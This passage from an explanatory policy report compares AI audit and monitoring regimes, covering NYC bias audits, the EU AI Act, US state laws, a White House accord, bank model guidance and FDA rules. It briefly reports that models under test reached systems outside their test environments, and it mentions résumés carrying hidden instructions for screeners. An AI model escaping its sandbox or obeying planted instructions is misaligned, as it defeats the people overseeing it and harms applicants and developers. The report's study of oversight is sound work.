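The stronger criticism is that the city never defined a good audit. During the rule-making, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the law a "landmark framework" but asked the city to clarify what would count as an adequate audit. Its comment is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The final rules specify the arithmetic in detail but let the auditor choose the test data, which is how an employer could publish an audit of random numbers.

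Several of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations would fix this without setting a pass mark. Employers would register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, old audits would stay online, and every audit report would include the version of the tool tested. These changes would cost little compared with the audit itself and would let outsiders see which employers had not registered an audit.

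### Duty or defence in other states

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims but do not require an annual audit. Whether the employer tested, how good the testing was and how the employer responded to the results can all matter to a claim. An employer that found a ratio of 0.60 and did nothing would therefore be poorly placed to defend one, even though it would satisfy New York City's audit rule. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that the state was examining such tools more closely.

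Illinois amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice that they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Employers therefore have good reason to test their AI screening tools, but the amendments do not prescribe a calculation like New York City's.

Colorado planned the broadest duty of the three. Its 2024 AI law would have required many employers to assess high-risk systems annually for discrimination. A US Justice Department task force set up to challenge state AI laws made Colorado its first target, and Gioino reports that the state "gutted" the law five weeks after the suit.

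## Rules for the most capable models: adversarial testing and outside assessors

Rules for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, focus on red-teaming and outside audits. They leave the choice of tests and pass marks largely to the developer, whereas New York City specifies how to calculate the results of a bias test. The duties fall on the company that developed the model, and the employer and the vendor of the résumé screener don't take them on just by paying to use the model.

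### The EU's duty of adversarial testing

The EU AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models so capable or so widely used that they could harm public health, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the main testing duty, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in order to find and reduce systemic risks. According to activemind.legal's *Article 55*, they must also assess the sources of those risks and report without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The reports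 cover serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

The article doesn't specify who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a developer could rely on its own red team. The article also doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, and a single legal maximum would mean little because such rates are so hard to compare.

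A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for the few that Article 55 covers. The second paragraph of *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor an official European standard to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

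A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter writes a Model Report before release and gives it to the AI Office. The report describes the evaluations and their results, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also states the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation.

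Five samples help a reader see what a test involved, but they are a poor check on the judge's accuracy. If the judge had misclassified a tenth of the outputs, five random samples would include at least one error only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The chapter goes further than the Act on outside testing. In addition to doing its own testing, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. Qualified evaluators have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must get enough time, computing power and access to do the work properly, which can include using a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

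Under the code, a result can count as a failure, but the developer sets the standard. It decides in advance how much of each systemic risk it will accept and commits not to proceed if the model exceeds that level. An outside evaluator who thinks the level is too high can say so in a report, which the developer must pass on to the AI Office, but the evaluator cannot stop the release.

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but unequal treatment of job applicants is not one of the four. Even an excellent Model Report on the model underlying the employer's screener may therefore include nothing about how many women the screener would advance.

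### Audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

US states have moved towards requiring outside audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws passed in 2026. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, and sets rules for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. The auditor can therefore compare the company's conduct with its published framework. But because the developer writes the framework, the audit has the same weakness as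 a process certificate, in that a company can comply fully with a lax policy.

California has so far created a framework for AI audits. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", US legislators' term for these auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use any.

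Virginia is still deciding what to require of auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license them and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a nonbinding discussion draft from June, includes a section on audits by independent verification organizations.

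The Transparency Coalition compares these auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The comparison supports outside audits only if bad audits eventually become public. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its auditor, but an AI auditor could miss a dangerous weakness and keep its reputation for years if nobody exploited it.

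### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that developers of frontier models should establish:

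1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
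4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about unintended access arose because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says legislation may eventually make sense.

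The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the same day to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings.

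On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. A board committee that meets in January could learn at most whether the controls are well designed. If the auditor then examined how the controls operated over six months, as in some SOC 2 reports, that period would end in late July 2027.

| | Who assesses | Who receives the findings | What counts as failure |
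|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and its code | The developer and, with exceptions, qualified outside evaluators | The AI Office | A risk above the level the developer set for itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party, every year | The public, under the Act's publication rules | Breaches of the law or of the developer's safety protocols |
| White House accord | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | Controls that don't work, with no common test for deciding this |

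### Four levels of assurance

Audits under these rules could range from a week of testing through a public website to months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Unlike accountants' categories of limited and reasonable assurance, these levels also reflect how much of the company the auditor examined and how much they had to take on trust.

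| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system appeared to have the stated properties, provided that information was accurate | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The conclusion also covers how the company manages risk, and depends less on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
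| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across systems and procedures | The conclusion is firmer, but major deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer runs ten dangerous-capability tests and shows the auditor only the eight with reassuring results. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might check all eight correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. At AAL-2, the auditor would have a better chance of finding the other two, perhaps in internal records or through staff interviews. A reader of the audit report could rule out this kind of omission only at AAL-4.

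AAL-1 represents the top of current practice, and most outside assessments fall short of it. Brundage and colleagues say that most rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give outsiders more access, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

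The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Red-teaming provides useful evidence about the first three. Drift monitoring is also relevant, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would provide only the periodic examination.

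The proposal has no separate category for bias testing. An auditor could treat unequal selection rates as unintended behaviour, but the proposal's examples concern wrong goals and unreliable performance. Like the EU code, the proposal would give the employer in the hiring example little direct help.

Several of the paper's 48 listed contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so they may gain from a larger audit market. But they acknowledge that the two highest levels are out of reach, so the paper is a useful guide to what today's audits cannot establish.

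### Who is qualified to assess

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord never defines who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work.

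Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. That is a reason to treat her views on who should count as qualified with caution, but her point about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on those views. She accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and warns against making assessments too expensive for smaller developers.

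Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Accreditation alone would not prevent such shopping. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each accredited auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it could hire three and publish only the best report, its chance would rise to 49%.

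The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to address this problem with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers no longer choose their own. Developers would still pay, but an auditor would have less reason to please any one of them. But the fee scheme is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out.

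The Federation chose private auditors partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The clearinghouse it proposes could also come under political pressure, since the government would oversee it.

The opposing worry is that licensing would exclude people who are good at finding faults. Licences usually reward formal qualifications, established procedures and the money to pay for both, and skilled red-teamers may have none of these. A licensing rule might have kept out the four people behind most kinds of widely applicable attack in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

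It is also unclear what a licensing exam should test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on the key risks. A state that wrote detailed licensing criteria now might lock in methods that soon prove inadequate.

Anthropic has favoured a looser approach. It circulated a confidential bill in Congress that would not have required evaluators to be licensed, The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Without a licence requirement, capable newcomers could work as evaluators, but developers, including Anthropic, would also have a wider choice of who examines them.

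An assessor's qualifications matter most when the assessor reports finding nothing, because the reader then has to rely on that person's skill, effort and honesty. They are irrelevant when someone finds a way to make a model produce something dangerous, because the developer can reproduce the failure. This is a good argument for requiring accreditation of whoever signs the overall conclusion, while letting anyone who can do so safely search for faults.

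Parts of *Frontier AI Auditing* fit this division. It would let auditors subcontract to specialists or form consortia, offer tiered accreditation with specialty endorsements, and legally protect good-faith safety researchers who follow established practices. California's ban on unregistered auditors could also fit, if the state applies it only to those who issue audit conclusions rather than to everyone who tests a model.

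## Banking and medical devices: where monitoring is already required

Banks and hospitals were using systems that make thousands of small decisions long before anyone wrote rules for frontier models. US bank supervisors published detailed advice on monitoring models in 2011, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a procedure for AI devices that change after sale. Neither amounts to a strict requirement, because US supervisors no longer criticise banks for ignoring the advice and the FDA's procedure covers only changes that a manufacturer has planned.

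### Comparing predictions with what happened

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. The guidance divided model validation into three parts: evaluating the model's design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes (OCC, 2011).

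Validators were generally to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. They also needed the authority to challenge its developers and users. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the problems were resolved. Banks were to review every model, including those bought from vendors, at least once a year.

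Back-testing compares a model's predictions with outcomes from a period that wasn't used to build the model. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect about 50 defaults. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the number will fall between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time. If 70 borrowers default, the validators investigate whether the model has a fault, such as leaving out something important, or the result was due to chance. A realistic range is wider, because many borrowers lose their jobs at once in a recession.

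The guidance called for a bank to redevelop a model when outcomes fell outside the acceptable range consistently, not just in one year. Before replacing a model, the bank was to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and to make further changes if the new one did no better.

Banks were also expected to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff reverse a model's decision. If loan officers often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision. The employer's résumé screener produces no such evidence about rejections, because recruiters never see the applicants it rejects.

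### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation but is much less prescriptive.

| | 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
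| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Outcomes that stay outside the limits | The bank should redevelop the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in building or using the model | Experts need enough independence to stay objective, and rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
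| Generative AI | The guidance predates it | Excluded |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices.

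Each bank also sets its own performance limits. In its rule on the role of guidance, the OCC says it intends to limit the use of numerical thresholds and to treat any it gives as examples. A bank could therefore choose a lax limit, just as a company with a certified management system can. Banks have a financial reason to avoid lax limits, because they lose money when a model underestimates defaults. That incentive doesn't protect creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, because loans that were never made don't appear among the bank's losses.

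### Generative AI in banks

If a bank used a language model to score loan applications the way the employer scores résumés, the April guidance would not cover it. Under the guidance, banks choose suitable controls for such systems through their own risk management.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November titled with the administration's new name for AI, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

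According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adjust their metrics, limits and escalation procedures to those consequences. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The firm adds that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. An examiner can therefore ask a national bank how it monitors a generative model, but neither OCC document requires the bank to set a limit on the model's errors.

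In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

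In Britain, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology", so a bank cannot exempt a model just because it is generative. The principles took effect in May 2024. They cover vendors' models, call for independent validation, and expect the bank to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework. However, they are aimed only at firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

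The PRA still relies on the principles and discussed their application to AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). In *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), the PRA tells firms with that permission to assess their stress-test models against the same principles.

### Medical devices that change after approval

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This is awkward for AI software, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application.

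The FDA set out what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. No such rule applies to hiring software, but the vendor of the résumé screener could write a similar plan.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | Equivalent for the résumé screener |
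|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it is automatic, and whether every site receives it | Replace the hosted model with a newer version, for the same kinds of job |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests, acceptance criteria and procedure for releasing the update | Rerun the 500 stored résumés, the name swaps and the 200 attacks, with a pass mark for each |
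| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Which applicants could lose interviews, and how the tests would reveal it |

Acceptance criteria need precise wording. Suppose a plan requires a retrained device to detect at least 80% of cases of a disease, and it detects 164 of 200 (82%) in testing. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 87%. The device passes if the criterion applies to the estimate and fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. A manufacturer that chose between these interpretations after seeing the result could pass a device that should have failed. If a change fails its criteria, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change.

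The plan controls the changes the manufacturer makes to the device. If a hospital starts treating different patients while the software stays the same, the plan need not require any action. The vendor's version also could not cover unannounced changes to the hosted model.

The FDA has begun to address how AI-enabled medical devices perform after release. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor performance in use. In September 2025 it published a request for public comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. The agency asked which metrics and data sources hospitals and manufacturers use in practice, what prompts further evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines. The request did not propose new requirements.

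### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

The best-known shortfall in a hospital involved a model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it without FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019.

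The researchers identified sepsis in 2,552 of the stays and compared those cases with the scores the model had given beforehand. The model's AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing gives 0.5, was 0.63 at Michigan. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the figures were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
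| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. A different threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms, but it would have increased the other, and the 0.63 would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

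Drift is an unlikely explanation, because nothing suggests that the model ever performed as well at Michigan as Epic stated. Epic built it on records from three other health systems and defined sepsis differently, so differences between sites may have contributed. Much of the gap probably came from the timing of the predictions. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, a patient's record often contains signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis.

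A later Michigan study supports this explanation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did little better than guessing once they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. A score that identifies patients doctors are already treating can look accurate but be of little use as a warning.

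Monitoring the inputs would not have exposed the problem. A monitor that used the hospital's first three months as its baseline would have compared one period of poor performance with another and found no change. Comparing Michigan's patients with those in Epic's data might have shown differences between the sites, but not the effect of timing.

Outcome data would have quickly exposed the sepsis model's low detection rate. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month. If the hospital had decided beforehand that the model must catch at least half of them, it would have expected alerts for at least 120 patients a month. It would have seen about 80, a shortfall that chance alone would almost never produce.

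The same model later suffered real drift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital switched it off in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began raising spurious alerts. Input monitoring could have detected the change in patient mix. The hospital could respond quickly because a committee already oversaw its clinical AI and had the power to switch models off.

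### What the employer could copy

Bank validation and the Michigan cases suggest that outsiders can rely on monitoring if the organisation sets limits beforehand, makes someone responsible for it, collects outcome data and commits to act. The employer could meet most of these conditions for its résumé screener, though collecting outcome data would take some effort.

Limits have to allow for chance. Suppose the employer receives 600 applications from men and 600 from women each quarter, and the long-run selection rates are 50% and 42%, a ratio of 0.84. By chance alone, the ratio would fall below 0.80 in about 22% of quarters. A rule that triggers action only after two low quarters in a row would raise a false alarm in only about 5% of pairs of consecutive quarters. If the women's long-run rate fell to 35%, the same rule would detect the change within two quarters about 95% of the time. Waiting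 for two low quarters can delay action by up to six months, so the employer might add a lower limit that triggers action after one quarter.

The screener's owner could be a senior manager at the employer who has the authority to suspend it. Someone who neither chose the product nor depends on its success should check the monthly results, as bank validators do. The employer would remain responsible for this work even though the vendor refuses to reveal its prompt or model. The April 2026 guidance still recommends that banks validate and monitor vendors' models when they cannot see the code.

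The employer's monitoring is weakest on outcomes because the employer has no outcome data for the applicants it rejects. Michigan, by contrast, could count the cases its model missed because doctors diagnose sepsis whether or not an alert appears.

The employer could fill part of this gap by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. Of 4,800 applicants a year, the screener might reject about 2,600. If the employer interviewed 130 of them and found 26 suitable, it could estimate that the screener rejects about 520 suitable people a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 340 to 700. Interviewers' opinions don't measure job performance directly, but if the employer hired some of the 26, it could compare their performance with their scores.

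No rule described so far requires the employer to act on what its monitoring finds, but the employer can commit to doing so in a written policy, for example by promising to send every application to a recruiter while a breach remains unexplained. It would need enough recruiters to do this, and a contract that lets it return to the vendor's previous version of the screener. For each breach, an auditor could then check when the manager learned of it, suspended the screener and allowed it back into use.

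## The EU AI Act: the evidence required for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk AI system choose its own limits for the system's performance, as US banks can for their models. The provider will have to set these limits before testing, keep signed test reports and monitor the system after sale. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, nobody outside the company has to check this evidence before the system goes on the market.

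Suppose the employer also recruits for a warehouse in the Netherlands. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. One is employment, which includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some systems in these areas that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, as the résumé screener does. The vendor is the provider and has most of the duties. The employer, as the deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign people to oversee the screener and monitor how it works.

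The rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

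### Thresholds that come before the test

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale, using predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

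A vendor that obeys this rule cannot run a test first and then pick the measure that looks best. But the Act doesn't prescribe the metrics or the thresholds, or explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. For the screener, the vendor could choose either of these:

- The impact ratio in the test sample is at least 0.80.
- The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.80.

For the 800 applicants in the running example, the ratio is 0.84 with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98, so the screener passes the first test and fails the second. If the selection rates stayed at 50% and 42%, the vendor would need about 3,850 applicants of each sex to pass the second test, which is more than a year and a half of the employer's applications.

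The second version fits the word "probabilistic" better because it limits the chance of passing by luck. A screener with a long-run ratio just below 0.80 would pass the first version almost half the time and the second only about 2.5% of the time. But a vendor with few applicants could fail the second version even if its screener treated everyone alike.

### Bias in data and bias in decisions

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

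The vendor has never seen the data used to train the language model it rents. Under Article 25, as amended, the vendor and the model's supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus now allows fines for breaches of this duty. The agreement might give the vendor a description of the training data, but that probably wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will treat women who apply for warehouse jobs.

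Well-chosen data don't guarantee equal outcomes, and Article 10 doesn't mention selection rates. These come under the Article 9 tests and Annex IV, which requires the provider to document its metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts". The EU requires a pass mark but lets the provider choose its value and the calculation, whereas New York City prescribes the calculation and sets no pass mark.

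### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare ethnic groups, a tester has to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, like health, religion and sexual orientation, as special category data, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not in this category, so comparing applicants by either needs only an ordinary legal basis.

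The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The employer has therefore been able to rely on it since 27 July 2026, if its processing is strictly necessary and meets these conditions:

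- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The employer pseudonymises the data, secures them and restricts access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. An employer that chooses to can probably meet the first condition, because swapping names on invented résumés misses some kinds of bias.

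The ban on access by others is a bigger obstacle. If the employer holds data on applicants' ethnicity and the vendor wants selection rates by ethnicity, the employer could calculate the rates itself and send only those. An outside auditor who wanted to trace the rates back to individual applicants might have no right to see the data, and nobody could trace them once the data was deleted.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

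Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured.

For the screener, accuracy would probably mean agreement with recruiters' grades. A vendor could truthfully declare 88% agreement without showing that either the recruiters or the screener can pick good supervisors.

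The system must also resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its output, including with inputs designed to make the model err, such as a résumé with hidden instructions. Red-teaming is the obvious way to test this, but Article 15 doesn't mention adversarial testing, which the Act expressly requires for the most capable general-purpose models. A vendor might therefore submit only a description of its filters, and an authority could fairly object that this doesn't show whether the filters work.

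Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system. It must cover how and how often the provider tests the AI system, how it manages data and modifications, what records it keeps, and how it monitors the AI system after sale. A small provider may scale these procedures to its size if they remain rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

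Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs data on decisions and, where possible, outcomes to make that judgement, because monitoring inputs alone is not enough. It depends on employers to supply this data.

The article sets no metric, frequency or alarm threshold. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring systems. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by saying it lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. The change will also make it harder to compare monitoring across vendors.

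Monitoring can lead to a duty to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a gap in selection rates that amounts to unlawful discrimination could qualify. The provider would then have to notify the national authority. But if neither the provider nor the employer compares selection rates, they may never discover the gap.

### Signed and dated test reports

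The provider collects its evidence in a technical file, and Annex IV lists what the file must contain. The file must identify the system's version and describe its data, known limitations and expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups. It must also include the test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

Vendors must file all test reports, so one that tested its screener on four samples would have to file four. This makes it harder to publicise the best result and omit the others. The date helps an authority check that the vendor set the threshold before it had the result. The signature identifies who takes responsibility for a test, but doesn't make the test suitable for the claim.

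The three activities supply much of the file, but each leaves something unproved.

| Activity | Requirements it serves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | Thresholds (Article 9), examination of data (Article 10), discriminatory impacts (Annex IV) | Equal treatment of groups the vendor didn't compare, or of one employer's applicants |
| Red-teaming | Foreseeable misuse (Article 9), resistance to attack (Article 15) | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried |
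| Drift monitoring | Newly discovered risks (Article 9), consistent performance (Article 15), continuing compliance (Article 72) | That the screener was good enough at the start |

Article 14, on human oversight, needs separate evidence, such as a study of how often recruiters notice and overrule a bad score.

### Most providers assess themselves

Under Article 43, the vendor of a hiring system judges its own evidence before sale. This procedure, called internal control, requires the vendor to check its quality management system and technical file against the Act. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

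Other systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, currently involve notified bodies. Providers of these systems can still choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. The other seven areas, which include education, credit and policing, generally rely on internal control. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

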